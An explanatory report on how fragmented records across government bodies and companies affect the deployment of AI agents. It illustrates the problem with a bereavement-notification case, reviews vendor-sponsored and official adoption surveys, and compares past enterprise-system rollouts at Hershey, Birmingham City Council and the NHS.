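# Fragmented institutional data and the deployment of AI agents

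## What is fragmented institutional data, and what does an AI agent need from it?

Fragmented data means records about the same people, things or events that sit in separate systems and do not match or connect. Almost every large institution has some. A hospital files a patient under its own number, the tax office files the same person under another, and a pension fund may use a third. *Challenges in using data across government* (2019), a report by Britain's public-spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, found more than 20 different identifiers for people and businesses across ten government bodies. Public bodies mostly built each system to solve one local problem, and the European Commission's *Interoperability layers*, a chapter of its guidance on joining up public services, likens the result to islands.

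Staff and the public have coped with fragmented data for decades by retyping information, telephoning and posting certificates. AI agents have made the problem more important. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using software tools, with limited human direction. Someone who asks an agent to handle the paperwork after a death expects it to get the records changed, not just list instructions as a chatbot would. In the OECD's *Governing with agentic AI* (2026), officials from several governments describe a person who sets the goal and the boundaries "rather than directing each step". A common claim is that fragmented data holds such agents back, since they can do little with records they cannot read, match or alter.

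The more an agent does without people, the more it needs from the records. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Agents*, grade systems that work on data from Level 0 (fully manual) to Level 5 (fully autonomous). At Level 1, the software suggests a database query and a person runs it. At Level 2, it runs the steps itself, following a procedure that people designed. At Level 3, it plans the whole procedure while people supervise. A clerk who runs a suggested query will probably notice if it returns the record of a different Mrs Jackson, but a Level 3 agent may use that record in every later step. Luo and colleagues list such cascading errors among the differences between data agents and agents in general.

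### One death, four records

Suppose that Samantha Jackson dies and her daughter reports the death to the local authority. An agent working for the council must then get her tax, pension, housing and benefits records updated. Britain already has a form-based service for this, Tell Us Once, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government review* (2025) credits AI with savings in the benefits department's handling of bereavement notifications. The paperwork around Tell Us Once is also a good guide to what the job requires. The identifiers below come from the National Audit Office and Buckinghamshire Council's *Tell us about the death of a pensioner member*, and most of the consequences come from the government's guide *What to do after someone dies*.

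| Record | Identifiers in use | What the death should set off |
|---|---|---|
| Tax | National Insurance number; unique taxpayer reference | Settle personal tax, cancel credits |
| Council pension | National Insurance number; the fund's own member number | Stop payments, reclaim any overpayment |
| Housing | Council tax reference; address or property reference number | Cancel Housing Benefit, inform housing staff |
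| Benefits | National Insurance number; a different number for each benefit | Cancel State Pension and other entitlements |

The agent has to find these records before it can use them. For each fact there should be a system of record, the system whose entry an institution treats as authoritative. For Jackson's death, that is the local register of deaths. (The health department keeps a separate register of certified causes of death, so even here an agent could consult the wrong list.) For the size of her pension, it is the pension fund's payroll. But there is no master list of the bodies that hold a record of her. The National Audit Office found that earlier attempts to map the government's data stalled because the data was so fragmented and the detail so burdensome. Tell Us Once gets round this by relying on the family, in this case Jackson's daughter, to help locate the records. The family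 may have to supply a passport number, a driving licence number, vehicle registrations and the names of any council services that the dead person used.

The agent also needs each system's schema, which describes the database's tables, fields and permitted values. Without it, the agent may confuse the column for the date of death with the one for the date a clerk recorded the death.

Next the agent must match records. A join key is the identifier used to match records about the same thing in two tables or systems, and the best one for Jackson is her National Insurance number. *Before you start*, the Department for Work and Pensions' checklist for the Tell Us Once form, lists that number as compulsory for several public pension schemes and only helpful elsewhere. Where it is missing, somebody has to decide whether differently written records refer to the same person or thing, which is called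 entity resolution. The National Audit Office gives the example of a Sam Jackson in one department who may be Samantha Jackson in another. Businesses have the same problem. For *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026) interviewed six companies that were building agents to query their data, and mismatched join keys were a recurring difficulty. In the benchmark that followed, a book might be "bid_123" in one database and "bref_123" in another, which a simple rule can fix. Such a rule does not work for the benchmark's award numbers, because the researchers had randomly replaced zeros with the letter O, separately in each table.

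Small error rates add up. If each of the four matches succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, all four succeed with probability 0.95⁴, or about 81%. Roughly one family in five would then have at least one record missed or wrong. The 95% is illustrative, and independence is an assumption. If a single cause, such as a misspelt surname on the certificate, lies behind every failure, the matches fail together and all four succeed in 95% of cases. If failures never coincide, the figure is 80%. With independent matches, a second check that repairs half the failures in each would raise each success rate to 97.5% and the joint rate to about 90%. Tell Us Once has a slow check of this kind. According to Southampton City Council's *Informing services of a death*, families need to follow up if a department has not confirmed within a reasonable time, usually a calendar month.

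The two kinds of matching error also have different consequences. If the agent misses Jackson's pension record, the payments continue until someone notices, and the fund then asks her next of kin or estate to repay the money. If the agent picks the record of a different Samantha Jackson who is still alive, that pensioner's income stops.

Once the agent has opened the right file, it has to interpret it. Jackson and her husband may have claimed a benefit jointly. In that case, her death ends her part of the claim, but he may still be entitled to something. A field that reads "closed" might mean that the claim has ended or only that it has moved to another office. A similar mistake is possible when a child dies. According to the government's guide, Tell Us Once can stop the child's own benefits, but parents who receive benefits as parents or carers must report the death separately.

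An agent also needs authority to see the data. Anyone using Tell Us Once needs permission from the surviving spouse, the next of kin, the executor or a joint claimant before passing on that person's details, and the Department for Work and Pensions includes a question about authority on its checklist. A council's agent would need a satisfactory answer to that question and a legal basis for opening a tax file that belongs to another body.

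An agent that is allowed to read a record may not be allowed to change it. Tell Us Once largely avoids this problem because it sends notifications, and each body then deals with its own records. An agent could do the same, and that may well be the sensible design, but staff or another agent at each body would still have to update the records. To update them itself, the council's agent would need a login or connection that accepts changes, limits on which fields it can change, and a person who answers for wrong entries.

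### Where the connection fails

Interoperability is the ability of separate systems to exchange data and use it with the same meaning. The European Commission divides it into technical, semantic, organisational and legal layers. The semantic layer covers both the format and the meaning of data, but it is useful to distinguish the two because a system can get one right and the other wrong.

The technical layer is the connection between systems. Today this is usually an API (application programming interface), a defined way for one program to request data or actions from another. Legacy systems, old systems still in use that are hard to update, connect or support, often lack one. The British tax authority runs systems written in COBOL, a programming language from 1959, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology notes that these need additional software before they can share data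 through APIs. The British government's *Updated Definition of Legacy IT*, from August 2026, is based on burden and risk rather than age. A system qualifies if, for instance, its supplier has stopped supporting it, too few staff understand it, or it relies on another legacy system. Where there is no API, an agent can sometimes operate the old software through its screen, mouse and keyboard, as a clerk would, which is known as computer use.

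One failure of format involved the NHS number, which the health service in England made its common identifier for patients. The National Audit Office reported that many hospitals kept using their own numbers because some of their software could not store that many digits.

Failures of meaning are harder to spot, and Universal Credit, a monthly benefit that falls as earnings rise, is a good British example. Employers report wages to the tax authority, which passes the figures to the Department for Work and Pensions. The two departments spent several years making their systems compatible, and in 2019 the National Audit Office cited the feed as a success. Danielle Johnson, a school dinner lady, earned £472 a month. She was normally paid on the last day of the month, the same day her benefit month began. When that day fell on a weekend, her employer paid her early, so two salaries counted towards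 one benefit month and her benefit was calculated as if she were a high earner. The following month she appeared to have earned nothing. In the Court of Appeal's *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020), Lady Justice Rose explains why the two months did not cancel out: in the month with no recorded pay, claimants lost the use of an allowance that lets them earn a certain amount before their benefit falls.

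The payments were genuine and the dates were correct, but "paid in this period" did not mean "earned for this period". The regulations were partly at fault, and the department reasonably argued that automatic calculation for millions of people needs clear, easily identified inputs. The court nevertheless found the treatment so irrational as to be unlawful. According to the Child Poverty Action Group, a charity that represented three of the four claimants, new rules from November 2020 allowed officials to assign the two payments to different periods.

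Organisational failures can occur within a single institution. North Northamptonshire Council's *Tell Us Once service* is a page for people who have just registered a death with the council, and it includes a warning that they must still inform the council tax team separately. That team then tells the electoral and housing teams.

At the legal layer, approval is slow even when the law permits data sharing. The Digital Economy Act 2017 lets British public bodies share personal data to improve services, but a new purpose has to go through a review board and then a minister, and some agreements take several months.

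### What "bad data" runs together

People who blame "bad data" for a stalled project may have any of four obstacles in mind, and each has a different remedy.

- The format is unreadable. The pension record reaches the council's agent as a poor scan, or as a file that only the fund's old software can open. Better software, including a better AI model, may solve this without any change at the fund.
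- The meaning is unclear. The agent reads "status: 4" without difficulty, but the schema has no explanation of the code. Other records may give it away. Otherwise somebody who knows has to write it down. Ma and colleagues met a version of this in companies, where some questions called for expertise that nobody could infer from the data alone.
- The institution refuses access. The tax authority has a clean, well-documented record of Jackson and will not show it to a council's software. The remedy is an agreement, or a change in the law.
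- The agent has no authority to write. It can see that the pension should stop and cannot stop it. Here the fund has to delegate a decision and settle who is liable for mistakes.

An AI agent can be refused access to records, or lack the authority to change them, regardless of the condition of the data. Cleaning the records does not solve either problem.

The four also don't cover an entry that is legible, clear and open to the agent but false. The Home Office used to share details of people it believed were in Britain illegally, and other organisations matched them against their own records to restrict services. In 17 of 169 reviewed cases where a bank or similar firm had found a prospective customer on the resulting list, the person should never have been on it or should have been removed. The data sharing worked as intended, so it passed these errors on to the firms.

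### What "a brake" can mean

The claim that fragmented data holds back AI agents could mean that institutions start using agents later, that they only ever use them for part of the work, or that each use costs more. These effects look quite different in practice, and the National Audit Office has an example of each from before agents existed.

The earnings feed for Universal Credit started later because it took several years to build, but it then ran automatically. For Carer's Allowance, a benefit for people who look after someone disabled, the data limited what automation could do. Newer systems matched claims against other records sooner and more accurately, but the data lacked information that officials needed, such as allowable expenses. Staff therefore had to check each carer's circumstances by hand, but there were too few of them and a backlog grew. Fragmented data can also raise the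 cost of work that does get finished. One department suggested that it used 300 people to combine and clean the data for a single large national analysis, which it completed.

A forecaster who mistakes a ceiling for a delay will expect full use eventually, but it may not happen until somebody changes the underlying records or rules. The same obstacle can act as any of the three brakes, depending on how an institution responds. If the pension fund takes nine months to sign an agreement with the council, the agent starts nine months late. If the fund shares only records that carry a National Insurance number, the agent never handles the rest. If it shares everything but requires a member of staff to approve every change, the agent can start at once and cover every case, but the council or the fund pays for the approvals.

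## Do surveys and adoption figures show that poor data slows AI agents?

Most of the evidence that fragmented data holds back AI agents comes from surveys of managers, and companies that sell data software paid for many of these surveys. Statistics offices, which have no commercial interest in the answer, also ask firms why they don't use AI. Their figures look far smaller, mostly because they count different firms. Economists have instead studied which firms adopt AI, regardless of what managers think the obstacle is.

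### What the sponsored surveys asked

Harvard Business Review Analytic Services, a commercial research unit of the magazine's publisher, ran two surveys in the same month. Cloudera, which sells a platform for storing and analysing company data, sponsored the one reported in *Taming the Complexity of AI Data Readiness*. Reltio, whose software merges records from different systems, sponsored the other, which it summarised in *Unlocking the data advantage in the Age of Intelligence*. Teradata, another data company, hired the pollster Wakefield Research for *Arrested Automation* (2026). Fivetran (2026), which sells software for moving data between systems, published an "Agentic AI Readiness Index" based on a survey by the venture capital firm Redpoint Ventures.

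| Survey | Who answered | When | Subject of the question | Leading answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard Business Review Analytic Services, for Cloudera | 231 readers involved in data decisions, at organisations at least exploring AI | October 2025 | Challenges in preparing data for AI | Silos or integration 56%; no clear data strategy 44%; quality or bias 41% |
| Harvard Business Review Analytic Services, for Reltio | 325 readers | October 2025 | Challenges in making company data usable for AI | Silos 46%; data talent 42%; unclear strategy 39% |
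| Teradata | 1,000 senior technology and data leaders in six countries | March–April 2026 | Barriers to deploying agents | Data lacks context 43%; data fragmented across systems 42% |
| Fivetran | 400 data professionals at firms with at least 2,000 staff (500 in Japan, Australia and Singapore) | Published May 2026 | Barriers to the firm's goals for agents | Data quality and lineage 42%; compliance and sovereignty 39%; security and privacy 39% |

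(The training company Enterprise DNA gives the dates of Wakefield's fieldwork as March 23 to April 5. "Lineage" is the record of where data came from and how it changed.)

Both Harvard Business Review questions assume that the data needs work, so a manager who thinks the main problem is that nobody has found a use for AI has no obvious way to answer. The 56% can therefore show that silos are a common problem in preparing data, but not whether they are a bigger obstacle than the price of the software or employees' distrust of it. Cloudera's *AI Adoption Accelerates, but 73% say their Organization Struggles* (2026) keeps this qualification, listing obstacles "when it comes to preparing data for AI". Reltio's *New Harvard Business Review Analytic Services Survey Reveals Massive Readiness Gap* drops it and presents the 46% who named silos as evidence of the "top barrier to progress".

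In two surveys in the same month, one research unit asked the same magazine's readers nearly the same question and got 56% and 46%. Two random samples of these sizes would differ by less than about eight points 19 times in 20. Neither sample was random, though, and the wording or the list of possible answers probably explains part of the gap.

Some surveys do ask about data alongside other obstacles. The planning-software company Pigment ran one in early 2026. Its *Barriers to AI use* (2026) ranks data quality or availability second to cost in the United States (40% against 41%) and Britain (35% against 37%), and third in Germany. In France, only 26% named it, well behind the 36% who named a lack of skills. For *The Data Readiness Index* (2026), Cloudera asked why returns on AI disappoint, and 22% cited data quality, 16% cost overruns and 15% weak integration into workflows. Data quality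 still ranks first, but 22% is far below the figure in the headline of the accompanying press release, *Nearly 80% of Enterprises Say AI Is Held Back by Data Access*.

The sponsor's business seems to influence what a survey finds. DataRobot sells a platform for building and running AI. Its survey of 413 practitioners and leaders in regulated industries, *The Unmet AI Needs Survey 2026* (2026), highlights security, infrastructure, cost control, dependence on one vendor, and the governance of agents. This can happen without anyone inventing results, because the sponsor picks the topics and a data engineer who spends the week repairing broken feeds will honestly report that broken feeds are the problem.

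Still, the answers help distinguish the obstacles. In Teradata's survey, about as many leaders complained about data lacking context as about data sitting in separate systems, so connecting the systems would leave much of the problem unsolved. The two answers that each drew 39% in Fivetran's survey are largely about permission rather than the state of the records.

The surveys provide weaker evidence of how the obstacles affect a project. Teradata first reports that 40% of leaders found that more than 40% of their AI pilots "pause before production" because infrastructure isn't ready. A few pages later, it says the same pilots "fail". Pausing suggests a delay, while failing perhaps suggests a limit on how much can be deployed. The respondents may not know which happened, since 69% of top executives believed that their organisation already ran agents, compared with 57% of vice-presidents.

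### Why more firms use agents than call themselves ready

Fivetran found that 15% of organisations rate themselves "fully prepared" for agents in production and, in a separate question, that 41% report already having agents in production. Even if every fully prepared organisation runs agents, they make up only 15 of those 41 points, so at least 63% of the organisations using agents went ahead without full preparation.

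The title of Fivetran's own commentary, *85% of enterprises are running agentic AI on a data foundation that isn't ready* (2026), misstates this result. If 41% of firms run agents in production, 85% cannot be doing so. The 85% are all those who rated themselves below "fully prepared", and many of them may be nearly there.

Fivetran sees the gap as recklessness and predicts that firms with poor data will get "faster failures". That may be true of some, but a firm whose data is poor overall can still be ready for a particular agent. An agent that chases late payments, for example, needs the invoices, the payments received and the customers' addresses, but not the personnel files. Teradata's chief data officer, Josh Fecteau, makes a similar argument in his employer's report. He says that describing all of a company's data is "likely the wrong goalpost" and that a company should start with the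 most valuable 20–50%. His argument is more persuasive because Teradata would profit from the bigger job.

Teradata's survey supports him. In it, 77% of executives reported that at most a fifth of their data was described well enough for agents, and 37% reported a strong positive return from agents. If everyone answered both questions, at least 14% (77 + 37 − 100) must have reported strong returns with mostly unready data, so by executives' own accounts such cases are not isolated.

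Brown (2026), in *AI Didn't Invent Your Data Problem*, draws a similar lesson from two studies that both found 7% of companies ready. Accenture's analysts graded 2,000 companies on their capabilities, whereas Cloudera's 7% was the share of 231 people who called their own organisation's data completely ready. The matching numbers are a coincidence. What Brown finds more telling is that Accenture's top companies concentrated on a few core parts of the business and improved their data as they went. (Brown also notes that both sponsors sell data work.)

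Fivetran also found that 98% of fully prepared firms are confident of a return on agents, compared with 16% of the least prepared. This doesn't settle whether poor data slows agents, because the same person supplied both ratings, and an optimistic respondent would rate the firm highly on each. The figures also measure confidence rather than actual returns.

This evidence suggests that firms do not wait for clean data before they start using agents. Poor data could still limit how widely they deploy them, since a firm with one agent handling one kind of invoice also counts as "in production".

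### What the official figures count

Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, asks firms that have considered AI but don't use it why they held back. In 2025, 70.31% of them cited a lack of expertise, 53.61% unclear legal consequences and 52.72% worries about data protection, according to *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, an analysis by the AI Council, an advisory body to the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry. Only 17.79% thought AI would not be useful to them.

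These percentages cover only the 11.1% of EU firms that had considered AI without using it, so the 70.31% equals about 7.8% of all firms (0.7031 × 11.1%). Eurostat's own figure, from unrounded data, is 7.76%. Both 70.31% and 7.76% are correct, but the choice between them can make the problem look large or small. The survey covers firms with at least ten staff and leaves out farming, mining and finance.

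Bulgaria shows how misleading the choice of denominator can be. Only 3.56% of all Bulgarian firms cite missing expertise, less than half the EU figure, because only 4.89% had considered AI without adopting it. Within that group, 72.69% cite missing expertise, slightly more than in the EU as a whole, so the low overall figure doesn't show that Bulgarian firms are comparatively well supplied with skills.

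Markeviciute's *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* gives Eurostat's 2025 figures on data itself for medium-sized and large firms, as shares of all firms of that size.

| Reason for not using AI | 50–249 staff | 250 staff or more |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | 10.51% | 10.32% |
| Data protection and privacy | 7.95% | 9.31% |
| Unclear legal consequences | 7.51% | 8.12% |
| Necessary data missing or poor | 6.51% | 6.94% |
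| Incompatible equipment, software or systems | 6.38% | 6.02% |
| Cost | 5.67% | 5.51% |
| AI not useful to the firm | 2.09% | 1.55% |

Missing or poor data comes fourth and incompatible systems fifth. Dividing one row by another cancels out the denominator, which makes these numbers easier to compare with the sponsored surveys. Medium-sized firms cite data about 62% as often as expertise, and large firms about 67% as often. If those ratios held for firms of every size, between 44% and 47% of all firms that had considered AI would cite data as a reason, and 41–43% would cite incompatible systems. These estimates are rough because they ignore small firms, which are most of the total, but they are close to Reltio's 46% and Teradata's 42%.

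The vendors haven't obviously exaggerated how many firms have trouble with data. The bigger problem is that their surveys omit or play down the other obstacles in the table. A European firm that fixed its records might well still lack anyone who could set up an agent, or a lawyer willing to approve it.

About 20% of EU firms used AI in 2025 and another 11% had considered it. Eurostat doesn't ask the remaining firms, roughly 69%, why they don't use it. Clean data would do little for a firm that has never considered AI. In the UK government's *AI Adoption Research*, businesses also most often cite a lack of identified need and limited skills as their reasons for not adopting AI.

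European figures suggest that data doesn't necessarily slow AI most in the countries where firms complain about it most. Finland's medium-sized firms complain more than any others in the EU about missing data (10.31%) and incompatible systems (11.82%), yet 37.8% of Finnish firms use AI, the second-highest share in the EU according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. Denmark has the highest share, 42%, and its medium-sized firms complain most about expertise. Complaints about data can accompany adoption because firms discover that their systems are incompatible when they try to connect them.

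The survey answers also don't track the pace of adoption. Across the EU, the share of firms using AI rose from about 13.5% in 2024 to 20% in 2025, although part of that rise came from Eurostat adding an eighth technology to its list. Over the same year, the share of hesitant firms citing a lack of expertise barely moved, from 70.89% to 70.31%. Firms that solve the problem are no longer counted as hesitant, and others take their place.

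Eurostat's figures have a more basic limit for agents in particular, because a firm counts as using AI even if it only generates advertising images, which doesn't require its customer records. Eurostat also doesn't ask AI users about barriers, so it misses a firm whose agent has been stuck for a year because it can't read the stock database.

### Where the claim that 95% of pilots fail comes from

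*AI Agent Pilots Fail on Data Integration* (Blake, 2026) claimed in an October 2026 headline that 95% of corporate AI pilots fail because of data integration, and credited a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

That study is *The GenAI Divide* (2025) from MIT NANDA, a project that promotes its own infrastructure for connecting AI agents. Challapally, Pease and colleagues called the findings preliminary. Between January and June 2025 they reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people from 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences.

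The report inconsistently describes the 95% as the share of organisations "getting zero return", the share of pilots without a measurable effect on profit, and the share of custom AI tools that never reach production. Of the organisations studied, 60% had evaluated custom or vendor-built AI tools, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into production. So 80 of every 95 organisations counted as failures had never run a pilot. Among those that had, a quarter (5 out of 20) reached production.

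The standard for success was also fairly high and subjective, since a tool counted only if users or executives said it had a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit. General-purpose chatbots did much better, with about 83% going from pilot to implementation. MIT NANDA describes its figures as "directionally accurate" and based on interviews, not company accounts.

The report lists data among the myths about what holds AI back. Its main explanation is that most tools don't learn from feedback or fit into the way people work. Participants rated resistance to new tools highest among the barriers they met. The report does blame "integration complexity" at one point, which gives Blake some support, but elsewhere it says the dominant barrier is organisational design, "not integration or budget". Blake's own article similarly calls the most common failure in agent deployments organisational.

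A 2026 survey by Informatica, another seller of data software, gives Blake better support. Half of the companies already running agents cited data quality and retrieval as their biggest barriers to production. This evidence is at least about agents and comes from firms that have used them.

Other counts of failure give quite different totals. ISG's *State of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) found 31% of the AI uses it studied in full production, double the share a year earlier. S&P Global (2025) found that the average organisation scrapped 46% of its trial projects before production, and that the share of companies abandoning most of their AI projects had risen from 17% to 42%. The 46% figure would count a project as a failure even if the company dropped it after three weeks because it was a bad idea, which is arguably a good use of a trial.

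### Do firms with better records adopt AI sooner?

Managers' opinions matter less if one can observe what firms do. *Advanced Technologies Adoption and Use by U.S. Firms* (2020), by Nikolas Zolas and colleagues, tried to do this with a 2018 government survey of more than 850,000 firms. Storing business information digitally was widespread and some use of cloud computing was common, but AI was rare. Most firms that used AI also used the more common technologies, which is consistent with firms adopting those first. *AI Adoption in America* (2024), by Kristina McElheran and colleagues, used the same survey and found that fewer than 6% of firms used any of five AI-related technologies, although most very large firms did.

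The ladder fits the claim that AI needs good records, since it is hard to train a model on paper files. But digital records are not necessarily connected, and cloud software can make fragmentation worse. Brown recalls asking in 2010 whether teams that bought their own cloud tools were building silos that nobody would ever integrate. A firm with its sales in one cloud service and its invoices in another is high on the ladder, but its records are still fragmented. AI was also different in 2018. A firm that wanted machine learning then often needed a large set of its own data to train a model, whereas an agent today is already trained and needs the firm's records to act on them.

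The larger difficulty is that big firms are more likely both to have connected records and to use AI. In Germany, 33% of firms with 10–49 staff used AI in 2026, against 73% of those with 250 or more, according to Destatis' *Enterprises using artificial intelligence (AI) technologies, by employment size class*. Suppose connected records have no effect on AI use, but 20 out of 100 small firms and 60 out of 100 large firms have them. At the German rates, about 63% of the 80 firms with connected records would use AI, compared with about 46% of the 120 without, because more of the firms with connected records are large. A researcher who ignored size would find a gap of 17 points and might attribute it to connected records.

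Comparing firms of similar size removes this error. Size can also bias the comparison in the opposite direction, because a large firm usually has more old systems to connect. MIT NANDA reports that the fastest mid-sized companies took 90 days to go from pilot to full use, while companies with over $100 million in revenue took nine months or longer. Fragmented data could explain that difference, but so could procurement committees.

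Money and skill are harder to account for because statistics offices measure them less well. AI World cites capital, infrastructure and technical staff as reasons large European firms have pulled further ahead of small ones. A firm with a strong technical department will probably have tidier records and also deploy agents sooner, even if the tidy records contribute nothing. A decision to use AI can also lead a firm to improve its data. Half the respondents to the Cloudera-sponsored survey planned to integrate data sources over the next year to prepare for AI.

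A randomised trial would deal with all of these problems. For example, a company with 60 branches might already plan to connect its customer and billing records but be unable to do every branch at once. It could choose at random which 30 go first, and give all 60 the same agent, training and permissions. Any lasting difference between the two groups, beyond what chance would produce, would then be the effect of connecting the records.

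When researchers can't assign firms to groups at random, an outside event may work nearly as well. If a software supplier gives all its customers an API on the same day, researchers can compare the change in those customers' AI use with the change at similar firms that use another supplier. This works only if AI use was following the same trend in both groups beforehand and the supplier didn't release its own agent in the same update, which it quite possibly did. Hospitals are an obvious place to look because a few suppliers provide much of their records software.

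Besides recording whether a branch "uses AI", either study would need to record when the agent completed its first case, to detect a delay, and what share of cases it finishes, to detect a limit on how much of the work it can do. Researchers would also need to count staff hours, because a branch with unconnected records can match the others' results by having clerks retype the billing data before the agent starts.

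## What happened when organisations tried to put all their records in one system?

In the 1990s many large companies replaced their separate systems with enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, a single suite that runs finance, stock, staff and orders on shared data. Governments and health services later tried the same. These projects are the obvious precedent for a forecast about AI agents, and at first sight they are discouraging, because several of the best-known ones went badly wrong.

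Companies' complaints about fragmented data in the 1990s were much like today's. Davenport (1998), in *Putting the Enterprise into the Enterprise System*, described big companies whose information was spread across dozens or even hundreds of separate computer systems. Owens Corning, which makes building materials, had 211 that it wanted to replace. An enterprise resource planning (ERP) suite uses one central database instead. When a sales representative in Paris enters an order, the software reserves the materials, schedules assembly in Taiwan and updates the accounts without anyone retyping the data.

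### What a rollout involves

Managers first have to settle definitions, such as whether "customer" means the same thing in every business unit. Monsanto, which then sold both farm chemicals and medicines, went from 24 coding schemes for its suppliers to one, and fully standardised 85% of the data in its system. It did not fully standardise customer and factory data because the units differed too much. Hewlett-Packard instead let each division install its own version of the system with only a little financial data in common, and its managers expected to spend well over a billion dollars.

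Companies then had to redesign their work around the software, which, in Davenport's phrase, "imposes its own logic". They used to decide how they wanted to operate and then buy or write software to suit, but with ERP they chose the software first. The supplier had built in assumptions about how a company takes orders or values stock, and the buyer could adjust these only through settings. SAP's R/3, the leading suite, had more than 3,000 tables of settings, and Dell spent over a year going through them. One company had a habit of sending its best customers goods that it had already allocated to somebody else, which its new system did not allow. A firm in that position can give up the habit, rewrite the software, or keep an old system and connect it to the new one.

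Staff then clean the old data and move it across. They remove duplicates, fill in fields the new system requires, translate old codes into new ones, load a trial copy and compare its totals with the old ledger. A pension fund would have to decide whether two records for Samantha Jackson belong to the same member before moving either one. Some systems stay where they are, and each needs a connection that somebody must build and maintain.

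Finally, the organisation tests the system and switches over, either all at once or in stages. Elf Atochem, a chemicals company with 12 business units in North America, switched one unit at a time. The second unit found that the system could not handle bulk shipments properly, so the team changed it and used the new version in the later units. When Davenport wrote, nine units were using the system, and the project was ahead of schedule and under budget.

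*Investment in Enterprise Resource Planning* (Hitt, Wu and Zhou, 2002) reports that installations took 21 months on average and typically cost about $15 million. Consultants accounted for 60% of the cost, software licences for 16%, hardware for 14%, and training and other internal staff costs for 10%.

### Hershey, 1999

The chocolate maker Hershey decided to replace its legacy systems in 1996. According to Panorama Consulting's *Hershey's ERP Failure*, the recommended timetable was four years, but the company allowed 30 months to finish before the Year 2000 date bug. (Panorama sells ERP advice and expert witnesses for lawsuits, so it isn't a neutral source.) Hershey also installed three packages at once: SAP's suite, a customer-relations program from Siebel and a logistics program from Manugistics. It missed its planned April 1999 start and switched over in July, when retailers were about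 to order for Halloween.

Hershey's orders stopped reaching shops. By September, the company expected annual earnings 8% to 10% below analysts' forecasts, according to CNNfn's *Hershey outlook turns sour* (1999). The trade magazine Baseline later put the lost sales at about $150 million.

Part of the trouble was a data fault. Dash (2002), in *hershey's back on track*, a blog post about Baseline's reporting, identifies what seems the simplest cause. The software treated stock as pallets stacked neatly in a warehouse, but in the rush before the holidays some of it was elsewhere. Hershey could therefore have the chocolate but no usable record of where it was. Cleaning the old database would probably not have helped, because it did not contain the missing information, which workers knew.

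The timing made any fault expensive. The magazine CFO quotes an estimate that a company needs three to six weeks after switching systems to find and fix problems. An April start would have given Hershey that time before the autumn rush. It is not known how much of the loss came from haste, how much from installing three packages at once and how much from the stock records, because Hershey declined Baseline's interview requests. Hershey Foods' *Proxy Statement and 1999 Annual Report to Stockholders* (2000) attributes the loss to the final phase of the new system, but also reports that the year began slowly because retailers already held too much stock.

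The damage didn't last. By the end of 2002 Hershey had upgraded the same SAP software on schedule and below budget.

### Birmingham City Council, 2022

Birmingham, one of Europe's largest local authorities, already ran an ERP system from SAP when it chose to move its finance and staff records to Oracle's Fusion. It budgeted £19 million and planned to launch the new system in December 2020, but the system didn't go live until April 2022. According to The Stack's *Cost of Birmingham's botched SAP to Oracle migration continues to balloon*, the council's suppliers approved the launch although the system was not ready.

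The lowest of three cost estimates is £131 million, nearly seven times the budget, and comes from a briefing by the Audit Reform Lab at the University of Sheffield. The Stack gives £144 million, and DatacenterDynamics reports an estimate of £216.5 million from the Audit Reform Lab. The totals probably differ in how much indirect damage they include, such as council tax that Birmingham could not collect.

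Birmingham's council hired consultants and temporary staff to clear tens of thousands of faulty transactions from its accounts. These errors look more like a result of the launch than a cause of its failure. Fragmented records are also unlikely to have been the main obstacle, since the council was moving from one integrated system to another. The auditors, Grant Thornton, blamed management. They found, according to Computer Weekly, that the people who decided to go live did not properly understand the risk. Local Government Lawyer adds that the programme's governance had fundamental weaknesses that nobody effectively fixed, and that heavy staff turnover made them worse. The council could not adequately control its finances for more than two years. In March 2026, *Councillor slams 'lack of respect' over delay* (Brock, 2026) reported that the repair was still delayed.

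### The National Programme for IT in the NHS, 2002–2011

In a far larger project, England's Department of Health wanted every patient to have a detailed electronic record that family doctors, community services and hospitals could all open. It signed five ten-year contracts worth about £5 billion. It planned to have systems in every NHS trust (a body that runs hospitals or other services) by the end of 2007 and to complete them by 2010.

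The National Audit Office's *The National Programme for IT in the NHS* (2011) reports that by March 2011 the contracts covered 122 acute hospital trusts, down from 171, and fewer than a quarter of those had a system. The Department and the NHS had spent £6.4 billion on the programme, including £2.7 billion on care records.

The watchdog stresses customisation, unfinished software and contracts as causes. Hospitals worked in different ways, so suppliers had to adapt the standard systems far more than the Department had expected. In London, the hospital software had 84 defects at one stage, when the contract allowed no more than 30. The Department then let London's trusts choose which modules to take, which raised the average price per acute trust by at least 18%. To stay within budget, it cut the number of acute trusts due to receive the software from 31 to 15. In the South, Fujitsu asked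 for more money for what it called new requirements. The Department regarded most of them as repairs and ended the contract in 2008.

The Public Accounts Committee's *Dismantled National Programme for IT in NHS* (2013) reports that the Department had also undertaken to find 160 trusts in the North and Midlands to take Lorenzo, the supplier CSC's system, but could not. This left the Department unable to bargain hard when CSC fell behind. By 2013 it assumed that 22 trusts would take Lorenzo. It estimated the whole programme's benefits up to March 2012 at £3.7 billion, half of what the programme had cost by then, although it expected most of the benefits to come later.

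Some of the programme worked. The Department completed a national broadband network and a system for storing and sharing X-rays, and said that the share of X-rays reported on within 48 hours rose from 40% to 75%. Hospitals have to agree on much less to share an X-ray than to share a whole medical history.

From 2009 the Department planned to link the systems that hospitals already had instead of replacing every one. It estimated that linking them would cost at least £220 million, compared with the £2.9 billion it still expected to pay the suppliers of care records systems. Linking required common standards, enough suppliers willing to adopt them, and a way to check that they had. The National Audit Office warned that a greater variety of systems increased the risk that they would not be compatible enough to support joined-up care.

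### How typical are the disasters?

Magazines seldom run long articles about successful payroll systems. Tarre (2026), in *Atturra completes Wyndham council's three-year overhaul*, reports a success at an Australian council that serves more than 325,000 people. Wyndham moved finance, purchasing, staff, property and other records from a mixture of old systems to a single platform in three years. Wyndham and Birmingham are single cases, so neither proves much about how such projects usually turn out.

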